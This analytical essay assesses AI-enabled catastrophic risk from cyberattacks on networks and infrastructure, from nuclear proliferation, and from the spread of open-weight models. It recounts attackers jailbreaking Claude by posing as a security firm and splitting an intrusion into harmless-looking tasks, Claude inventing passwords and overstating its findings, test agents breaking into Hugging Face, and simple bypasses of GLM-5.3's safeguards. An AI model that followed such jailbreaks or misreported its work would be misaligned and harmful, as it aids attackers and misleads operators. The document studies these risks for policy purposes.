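An attack on an organisation's network usually starts with reconnaissance, in which the attacker looks for weak points such as outdated software or reused passwords. The attacker uses one of these to get into a machine, then moves to others and gains administrator access. What happens next depends on the attacker's goal. A spy copies documents, an extortionist encrypts files and demands a ransom, and a saboteur damages data or equipment. Many attackers also have to stay hidden for weeks or months.

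AI models can now get from reconnaissance to control of a simulated company network without human help. There is much less evidence that they can hide from a competent security team or damage industrial equipment.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated networks for them to attack. One of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model had finished it before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 attempts later that month. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and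 completed Cooling Tower, a simulation that includes the computers that run industrial equipment, in 3 of 10.

AISI also measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, which would be almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above that trend. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks, which take experts between eight and twelve hours, so the test could not measure the model's limit. However, six tasks is a small sample, and AISI had estimated rather than measured most of the human times in the full set.

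These early networks were small, and AISI had deliberately planted weaknesses in them. AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took control of it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time. AISI gave the models only a goal. They formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The widely reported figures of about five hours and $50 come from its fastest run.

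Zero Energy had automated security software, but nobody was watching for intruders or removing them. It also had no cloud services or real users, and AISI had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons. A configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, so the test was closer to expanding an existing foothold than to breaking in from outside. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, gives some idea of how much the missing defenders might matter. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's individual network attack challenges but only 52% on avoiding detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but the model did not break into fully hardened ones.

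OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", its highest cybersecurity risk level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks the Zero Energy result supports the rating, but it tested the models without their cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that OpenAI tightened those safeguards for the public release and reserves a more permissive version for approved security professionals. Most would-be attackers therefore can't simply buy what AISI tested, although AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put downloadable models only four to seven months behind closed ones.

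Models can also succeed outside simulations. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### A state-linked espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm, and they split the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

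Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes made up passwords or reported public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its output.

Several outside experts thought Anthropic had overstated the case. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces that other companies could use to check its account, and said the attackers' methods were familiar. Dan Tentler, who runs the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everybody else does. China denied involvement.

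AISI's later results make this degree of automation easier to believe, but they cannot confirm who was responsible. The 80 to 90% figure is a share of the work, which is different from uplift. A team that hands over nine-tenths of its work might attack ten times as many targets, or the same targets with fewer staff. The operators knew enough to build a system that directed Claude through an intrusion, so this was mainly a case of AI saving skilled people labour, and it provides little evidence of what a beginner could do.

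### Low-skilled attackers in 2026

Better evidence of wider access came a few months later. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries. These devices control the traffic entering a network. The case is unusually well documented because Amazon's security researchers found the attacker's plans and tools on a server the attacker had left open. They judged that the attacker wanted money, had limited technical ability and used commercial AI services in every phase, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls*.

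The attacker got in through management pages that victims had left open to the internet with weak passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls' software. TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries* (2026) reports that the attacker then stole password databases and tried to get into backup systems. This is common preparation for ransomware, because a victim with working backups has less reason to pay. When a network was well defended, the attacker generally gave up and tried another.

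Trying thousands of targets is a sensible strategy for a thief, and with AI it takes little time or money. A failed attempt on a firewall wastes almost nothing, whereas a failed attempt to make a pathogen can take months. AI's help to unskilled hackers can therefore matter even if their success rate against any one target stays low.

By autumn, people with little skill could also download software that carried out much of an attack for them. Artex, released in August 2026, connects an AI model to hacking tools so that the model can run an intrusion. The FBI warned in November that criminals and states were using it, and that it let people "with minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints the alert, lists attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Artex's developer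 took the original down in October, but copies still circulate.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But Alexander Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC found the tools easy to detect and none of the exploited weaknesses new. Good basic security would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. It is also unclear how many would have happened without AI, since criminals may be using it in place of older methods. Stanton's *What is ARTEX?* (2026) reported no evidence linking Artex to the mid-November outages at Microsoft, American air traffic and several banks, though many people had wondered about a connection.

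### The worst cyberattacks so far

The costliest cyberattack on record is probably NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released in June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread by itself between computers and destroyed data in more than 60 countries. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall thousands of servers. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion, but nobody has firmly attributed a death to the attack.

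Ransomware in hospitals has killed people. It can cut staff off from records, delay test results and force ambulances to go elsewhere. In 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that a patient had died partly because of a slow blood test result, which was caused by an attack on a laboratory company the year before. The health economists Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay used records from Medicare, the US insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, to estimate that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The full toll must be higher, because they did not count younger patients or other countries. But even ten times the upper estimate is 670 deaths over six years, and a catastrophe would require about 1,500 times that number.

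NotPetya copied itself, as a contagious pathogen does. But malware usually just stops computers from working, whereas a pathogen can kill the people it infects. To kill large numbers of people, a cyberattacker has to disable something they need to survive and keep it disabled for longer than they can cope without it.

### Could an attack on infrastructure kill a million people?

The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*. In December 2015, Russian hackers attacked Ukraine's power grid without AI, cutting off about 225,000 customers in the west of the country after months of preparation. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within six hours.

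Cutting off electricity is the most serious route to mass death because water pumps, hospitals, food refrigeration and fuel deliveries all depend on it. In 2008 a US congressman asked William Graham, who chaired a commission on electromagnetic attacks, about a novel in which nine in ten Americans die within a year of losing power. Graham said that figure was in the correct range, but conceded that no country of that size had ever experienced such a loss.

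The closest real example suggests a much lower figure. Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and some residents had no power for most of a year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths over about the first five months, in a population of about 3.3 million. The same death rate across the United States would mean roughly 300,000 deaths. That estimate could be too high, because the storm killed some of those people directly and also ruined homes and roads. It could also be far too low, because Puerto Rico received food, fuel and engineers from the mainland, and nobody could supply a blacked-out United States on that scale. So a million deaths is conceivable if most of a large country loses power for many months.

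Causing an outage that long would be extremely hard. Engineers can restart a grid that has only been switched off, so the attackers would have to destroy equipment that takes months or years to replace, in many places, before the operators could disconnect it. The Idaho National Laboratory showed in 2007 that remote commands could wreck a generator. But grids combine equipment of different ages from different manufacturers, and an attack that works at one plant may fail at the next.

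AI could make attacks on power companies more severe. Studying hundreds of companies separately has required more specialists than almost any attacker has, but AI agents might do much of that work in parallel. Cooling Tower is early evidence that models can handle industrial systems, but it is a single simulation with no active defenders. Real operators also have manual controls and safety devices that don't depend on the network.

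Water systems look less promising to an attacker who wants a million deaths. Each utility serves a limited area, tests its water and can tell people to stop drinking it. The best-known suspected poisoning attempt, at Oldsmar, Florida, in 2021, may not have been an attack, since the FBI could not confirm that anyone had hacked the plant. A long failure of pumping and treatment would be more dangerous than poisoning because it would spread disease. In Yemen, where war wrecked the water and health systems, about 4,000 people died in a cholera epidemic with some 2.5 million suspected cases.

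Neprash and colleagues found that when ransomware hit a hospital, deaths among patients already there rose from about three in a hundred to four. American hospitals admit around 650,000 people a week, so if ransomware hit all of them at once and caused one extra death per hundred admissions, roughly 6,500 more people would die each week. That would be a mass-casualty attack, but it would have to last about three years to kill a million people. The death rate could be much higher because no unaffected hospitals would be left to take patients, though staff would restore some systems or go back to paper long before three years had passed.

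The people gaining most from easier hacking also have little reason to cause a national disaster. Ransomware gangs need victims who can pay, and causing one would bring armies and intelligence services after them. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their goals much. A terrorist group that did want mass death would still need to understand and damage many industrial systems at once, which is far beyond anything the FortiGate attacker did.

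States have more of the necessary skill, and in a war they might have the motive. US agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had broken into American energy, water and transport networks, apparently so they could disrupt them in a conflict. If AI helped such a group keep a country's power off while missiles were hitting the grid and repair crews could not work safely, a million deaths would become considerably more plausible. That danger would exist even if no amateur had access to a frontier model.

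## Does AI make nuclear weapons easier to acquire?

A handful of nuclear weapons could kill a million people in a day, while a cyberattack would probably have to keep a large country without power for months to kill as many. Only nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. No non-state actor is known to have acquired one.

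The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is obtaining the fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the kind a bomb needs, and states usually concentrate it with thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so states make it in a reactor and then separate it chemically from the used fuel. Both routes require large plants, years of work and specialised equipment subject to export controls. Designing the weapon takes much less work, as an American laboratory found in the 1960s.

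### A bomb designed from published sources

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design one for an imaginary "Nth country" using only unclassified publications. A third physicist joined them the following year. By 1967 they had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to work from. The weapon was too big for a missile but would have fitted in a lorry. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that gets government records declassified, reports that a Livermore weapons designer told the physicists it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima.

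The design work in Livermore's Nth Country Experiment took about three person-years. Livermore also estimated that, to make plutonium, the imaginary country would have to spend around $60 million on a reactor and processing plants, then $10 million a year on fuel and several hundred staff. A staff of 300 would do three person-years of work every four days, so an AI model that produced the design instantly would save the country very little labour. It might not save much time either, because the physicists could work on the design while others built the reactor.

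The experiment does not show that anyone could have done the same. The physicists were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and Livermore ran calculations for them on its computers. They also never built the device. *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), a post on a nuclear history blog, points out that designing a bomb on paper is far easier than producing the fissile material, making the parts and assembling them without a fatal accident. Much of that work depends on tacit knowledge, so AI might help more with it than with the design.

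### Why only nine states have the bomb

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine, although the technology is 80 years old and many more countries could master it.

Many of the countries that could have built a nuclear bomb did not want one enough to do so. The political scientist Montgomery notes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany did little more than explore the idea, and that Brazil and Argentina stopped at a limited programme. American protection gave several of these countries less reason to continue. About ten technically advanced countries have not built weapons even though they know how to carry out every stage of nuclear fuel production, which would also let them make fissile material. AI can't do much to lower the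 technical barrier for these countries because they already have this knowledge.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made secret programmes riskier. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian plants. Intelligence agencies look for undeclared plants, and exposure can bring sanctions or an attack, such as Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007. But the system has had serious failures. Before 1991, inspectors largely missed a big secret programme in Iraq.

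Montgomery cites research which found that personal dictatorships pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often, because they manage their programmes poorly. Libya under Muammar Gaddafi, for example, tried to buy nearly everything it needed.

### What Libya bought from A.Q. Khan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco in the 1970s. He used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme, then sold the technology abroad. Laufer (2005), in a chronology for the Carnegie Endowment, lists Iran, Libya and North Korea as recipients and warns that nobody knows the full extent of the trade. Khan's network had hubs in Malaysia, South Africa, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, according to The Dispatch (2021).

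Libya was the AQ Khan network's biggest customer. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* describes a deal that included the technology for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, uranium in the form that centrifuges use, and a weapon design. Libya still had no working plant when it gave up the programme in 2003, which suggests that a lack of information was not its main problem.

Montgomery attributes such failures largely to what Khan could not sell. Urenco had already abandoned the centrifuge design he stole. The plans were incomplete and did not explain why the engineers had chosen particular materials and dimensions. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its version, while countries that developed simpler centrifuges on their own took an average of two. Khan later said that Iran and Libya "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". His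 customers also used the same parts, which helped American and British intelligence follow the trade. In 2003 they tracked a shipment from the factory and had the ship carrying it, the BBC China, intercepted on its way to Libya.

Montgomery concludes that the network slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. That probably understates how much the network helped. Pakistan got the bomb, and North Korea was probably making its own centrifuges by 2009, which has helped it build a larger arsenal (its first test, in 2006, used plutonium). Iran's enrichment programme was still dangerous enough in 2025 for Israel and the United States to bomb it. The comparison with countries that worked alone may also be unfair, since those countries may have had better engineers to start with. But Libya is strong evidence that a government can have a design and a lot of equipment and still be far from a weapon.

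AI might have helped Libya with the technical know-how, for instance by working out why a centrifuge kept failing. The European Leadership Network's *The Fast and the Deadly* (2024) goes further and states that people who lack the knowledge to produce fissile material can acquire the capability with AI's help. This treats knowledge as the only obstacle, but Libya would still have needed trained workers, reliable suppliers and competent managers. AI advice has an advantage over Khan's services because it doesn't have to be shipped past intelligence agencies, though the buyer would still have to order the parts.

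### A race between hiding and detection

A state that can produce fissile material still has to avoid being caught before it has a weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) built a mathematical model of whether AI will make detection easier to avoid. They argue that AI, 3D printing and similar technologies improve steadily because companies profit from them, while detection improves in sudden jumps, usually after a crisis. For example, inspectors gained wider powers after the discovery of Iraq's programme, and governments got better at analysing trade data after the Khan network was exposed.

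The model gives a score P to states' ability to hide a weapons programme and a score D to the world's ability to detect one. What matters is the gap, P − D. Today's scores are assumed: 20 for hiding and 50 for detection, to represent the common view that detectors are well ahead. In the slowest scenario, the hiding score follows an S-shaped curve:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t))

Here t is the number of years after 2025. P starts at 20 and would double every three years if nothing slowed it, but it levels off towards 120. Detection stays at 50 until it jumps to 55 in year three and to 59 in year seven.

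The chance that the world detects an attempt depends on the gap:

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D)))

Under the paper's equation 5, detection is almost certain when detectors are far ahead, roughly 50% likely when the scores are equal, and close to 10% likely when hiders are far ahead. Equation 2, an earlier version, is printed with a reversed sign, so better hiding would make detection more likely. Allison and Herzog report 0.17 undetected attempts in the slowest scenario, which fits equation 5. Equation 2 would give about 0.32.

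They also assume that states begin secret weapons programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, or about a 5% annual chance of an attempt somewhere in the world. They get this by giving each of the ten technically advanced countries a 0.5% annual chance. As a check, they count four secret programmes uncovered between 1991 and 2024. Excluding the two that began before 1991 gives a rate of 0.06 a year. The check is weak because one of the remaining two programmes was in Syria, which was hardly an advanced nuclear country, and because the count omits any programmes that were never found.

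In the slowest scenario, hiders overtake detectors when P reaches 55. Solving the equation for P gives t ≈ 6.27, so the crossover comes after about 6.3 years. Hiders are then ahead for the remaining 3.7 years of the decade and escape detection up to 90% of the time. A rough calculation gives the expected number of undetected attempts:

0.05 × 3.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.17

The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.17), or about 16%.

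Allison and Herzog then speed up the growth in hiding ability. In some versions, the attempt rate also rises, to as much as four times its starting level, once hiders are so far ahead that more states are tempted to try. In others, governments make three large upgrades to detection in the first six years. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years, with the chance of at least one in brackets.

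| Initial doubling time for hiding ability | Fixed attempt rate | More states tempted | Heavy investment in detection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.17 (16%) | 0.17 (16%) | 0.003 (0.3%) | 0.003 (0.3%) |
| About 2 years | 0.26 (23%) | 0.36 (30%) | 0.13 (12%) | 0.13 (12%) |
| 7 months | 0.40 (33%) | 1.44 (76%) | 0.39 (32%) | 0.90 (59%) |

Investment in detection nearly eliminates the risk if AI progress is slow, but hardly changes it if progress is very fast and the rate at which states try to acquire a bomb is fixed. Allison and Herzog conclude that if progress is very fast, governments would do better to restrict the technology or give states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

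### How much the model can tell us

Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast, and its numbers depend heavily on their assumptions. With a fixed attempt rate, the expected number of undetected attempts could never exceed 0.45 in a decade, however good AI became, because the model assumes an average of 0.5 attempts and that at least a tenth are detected. The jump to 1.44 comes from the assumption that success would tempt more states to try. That is a reasonable guess about how governments behave, but Allison and Herzog say they based the size of this effect on plausibility rather than precedent.

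The ceiling on hiding ability may matter even more. Allison and Herzog set it at 120 to represent physical and material limits, while detection reaches only 59 without extra investment. Hiders will therefore eventually overtake detectors, and the speed of AI progress only determines when. If the true ceiling were 50, hiders would never get ahead. Allison and Herzog test ceilings from 100 to 140, all of which allow hiders to overtake detectors.

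A lower ceiling on concealment is quite possible, because an enrichment plant needs a building, electricity and specialised materials, and it gives off heat. Montgomery points out that a hall of 3D-printed centrifuges would be as warm as one of ordinary centrifuges, and that heat probably helped reveal a secret North Korean site. AI might help a government disguise its purchases or choose a less conspicuous location, but there is no obvious reason the government's ability to hide a plant should double whenever AI models' abilities do. By contrast, the final assembly of a weapon can take place in a small laboratory and is already hard to observe.

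The model also counts undetected attempts, not finished bombs. A state that escaped notice at first might be caught later or, like Libya, fail to make its equipment work. On the other hand, the model may overstate the current chance of detection. Its assumed starting scores put that chance at almost 100%, which is hard to reconcile with what happened in Iraq.

### Can states make use of the technology?

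Montgomery also argues that getting access to a technology is only the first stage. A weapons programme then has to learn to use it and fit it into the rest of its work, while other governments respond with export controls, sabotage and better monitoring. Much of the expected advantage can disappear at each stage. He expects AI to have a small net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons, partly because it can also help analysts find suspicious sites in satellite images. Early results from AI-assisted detection are mixed, and one attempt to use machine learning on news articles missed known proliferation risks.

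Allison and Herzog reply that AI differs from centrifuges because it is a general-purpose commercial product. Most countries already have people who can use it, much as Ukraine already had hobby drone racers, who became the core of its military drone force. This is a good answer to the worry that weapons scientists would struggle to use AI. It is less convincing about the rest of the programme, because Khan's customers had trouble with centrifuges and factories. The main disagreement is over whether AI can teach people to run those, and neither side has evidence like the trial Hong and colleagues ran with novices in biology.

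In *Revolution or Evolution*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) report on a year-long survey of experts for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, funded by a Pentagon agency. Between 20 and 42 people answered each nuclear question. Most agreed that AI could help with simulation and design if it had good data, but they were more sceptical that it could help with specialised parts. Bajema and Zarka summarise AI's effect on nuclear weapons as "efficiency, not accessibility". They think AI might speed up work or help a programme source materials covertly, but that it cannot produce uranium or plutonium and does not significantly reduce a programme's overall cost and risk.

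These are the opinions of a fairly small group, mostly from the United States and allied countries, about the AI of 2025. Some of the reasoning is probably out of date, such as the emphasis on chatbots that make things up. The argument about fissile material still holds, because even with a better model, somebody has to build the plant. Bajema and Zarka accept that robots able to do skilled manual work could change their assessment.

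Some of the disagreement disappears once we ask which states AI would help. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) use the phrase "bomb in a cave" for the fear that a terrorist group or weak state could use AI to skip the material barriers. They think this fear is legitimate but gets too much attention, and they are more concerned that AI could help technically advanced countries get past the remaining obstacles to a weapon. Herzog worked on both papers, so this isn't independent support for the model, but it fits the history better than the "bomb in a cave" scenario does. A country that already has enrichment plants and engineers could use good technical advice far more easily than Libya could.

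Diplomats have been slow to respond. The 2026 conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, and negotiators had already removed every reference to AI from the draft.

### What a terrorist group would need

Terrorists have even less chance than Libya of building an enrichment plant unnoticed. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) reports the findings of an expert committee that studied the subject for 18 months at the request of the US Congress, with access to classified information. States control almost all nuclear weapons, fissile material and design expertise. A terrorist group could therefore carry out a nuclear attack only if a state helped it, a state's controls failed, or a state collapsed. The committee did not foresee an imminent attack, but thought the number of groups with a motive was probably growing.

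A group that obtained fissile material would still need to turn it into a bomb, and AI could help with that. Robert Selden, one of the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment, thought terrorists could build one "if they're really technically savvy and have a lot of resources". Some groups may already have a design. Time's *A New Nuke Black Market for Iran* describes a warning from the International Institute for Strategic Studies that copies of the design Khan sold to Libya could have reached other countries or even al-Qaeda. There is no sign that al-Qaeda has come close to using such a design, which again suggests that the material is the main obstacle.

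AI could also help a group steal the material. Bajema and Zarka suggest that it could identify key staff, weak points in supply chains and gaps in physical security. AI agents that can break into computer networks would increase the risk, though a thief would still have to get past guards and carry the material away. States with poorly guarded stocks are most at risk of theft. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States spent decades helping Russia secure its weapons and material. That cooperation has largely ended, and the National Academies committee warns that the wider international effort has weakened too.

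One crude bomb might kill fewer than a million people. The Hiroshima bomb killed perhaps 140,000 by the end of 1945, but a similar explosion in the middle of a much denser city could kill many more.

The National Academies committee thinks terrorists are more likely to use a dirty bomb than a nuclear weapon. A dirty bomb scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and suitable material is easier to get because hospitals and industry use it. AI could make such an attack easier to plan, but the bomb would kill far fewer people than a nuclear weapon, and most of the damage would come from fear and the cost of the clean-up.

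## How quickly do dangerous AI capabilities spread?

An AI model is harder for governments to guard than fissile material because it is a file, and a copy works as well as the original. Once a closed frontier model can do something dangerous, the same ability can reach people outside the developer's control in four ways. Another company may publish the weights of an equally capable model. Training and running such a model may become cheap enough for many more groups. A rival may train its own model to imitate the frontier model's answers, or someone may steal the frontier model's weights.

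The first route is the easiest to measure, because researchers can run open-weight and closed models on the same tests. They usually report the lag between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. This lag gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers can download anything comparable.

### Four to seven months on cyberattacks

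In July 2026 AISI published its first comparison of this kind, which found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, performed about as well as frontier closed models from four to seven months earlier. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

The lower figure of four months comes from 70 separate tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The tasks range in difficulty from those suited to a technical person with little security experience to those suited to an expert with ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

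The upper figure comes from simulated networks, including The Last Ones, the 32-step attack that Claude Mythos Preview first completed in April. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it used only a few networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to stick to a long plan.

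At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although each attempt would probably make less progress. AISI did not run the open-weight models through their developers' services, so the real costs may differ.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. The networks had no active defenders, and the results apply only to hacking. AISI also warned that the results do not show whether open-weight models will repeat the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

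A joint assessment by the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), found that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model from July, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. This was less than four months after any model first finished the network. But Kimi K3 averaged only 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In 41 tests that involved building attacks from known browser flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so in about 20. Judged by its best attempt, Kimi K3 was only a few months behind the leading models, but it was much less reliable.

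### Why the estimates differ

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August 2026, and estimates differ on how far behind it was. The US government put the gap at around four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months, using an index built by the research group Epoch AI.

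The type of task accounts for some of the disagreement. In Anthropic's tests, according to AsiaOne, GLM-5.3 turned software flaws into working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. On full multi-stage attacks, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 succeeded at least once in 3 of 13 scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar assessment. Open-weight models seem to catch up first on short, well-defined tasks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that open-weight progress had already made restricting Mythos pointless. That conclusion was premature for long attacks, and Kimi K3's results in July support a more cautious view.

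A model can also lag behind the leading models by different amounts in hacking and in general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that the model matched Opus 4.6, released in February, at hacking, but overall matched only GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the general ability of open-weight and closed models. It measures each open-weight model's lag from the release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because it increases daily until a better open-weight model appears. Companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The lag at release has not steadily shortened. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024,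 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in 2026.

Tests with public questions probably make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can train on the questions, by accident or on purpose. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months when the questions were public, but by eight to ten months when they were private. Attacking an unfamiliar network is more like a test with private questions.

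| Estimate | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| US government, in AsiaOne | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

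A lag in months also has to be converted into a difference in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind on the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. The best closed model can therefore handle tasks about

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. The same calculation with AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking tasks turns a lag of four to seven months into tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. If AI progress speeds up, open-weight models could stay the same number of months behind while the difference in ability grows. Mozilla, which favours open models, also finds that their task length doubles every 3.9 months. Taken literally, that would put them ahead of closed models in about eleven months, which is a good reason not to extrapolate it.

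### What is known about biology

There is much less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks. CAISI tested how readily GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions, but not whether its answers were correct.

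A model's general ability is a rough guide to how much it can help laboratory novices. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, while Claude Opus 4 scored 143.4. Claude Opus 4 was one of the models in the Active Site trial of laboratory novices, which found no significant uplift. People can therefore probably download a model at least as helpful as some of those in the trial.

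The newer closed models are more worrying, especially Mythos 5, given Anthropic's judgement of how much it could help well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, so if open-weight models lag in biology by four to seven months, as AISI found they do in hacking, an open-weight equivalent would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. It might take longer, since laboratory work requires skills that hacking does not. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture, which loosely resembles troubleshooting at a laboratory bench. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on that test.

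### Why a release cannot be undone

A developer can monitor use, ban accounts, repair safeguards or withdraw a model only while it controls access to the model. Once the weights are public, people can copy them, share them and run them on private machines, so AISI describes the risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible. Releasing a safer version does not remove the copies people already have. The model's training to refuse harmful requests does carry over with the weights, but users can often reverse it.

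Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring can work on Z.ai's own service, but a criminal who downloads the weights has no reason to add either.

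GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak even before anyone modified the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude's safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Irregular also reported that the model refused none of the offensive tasks it was given.

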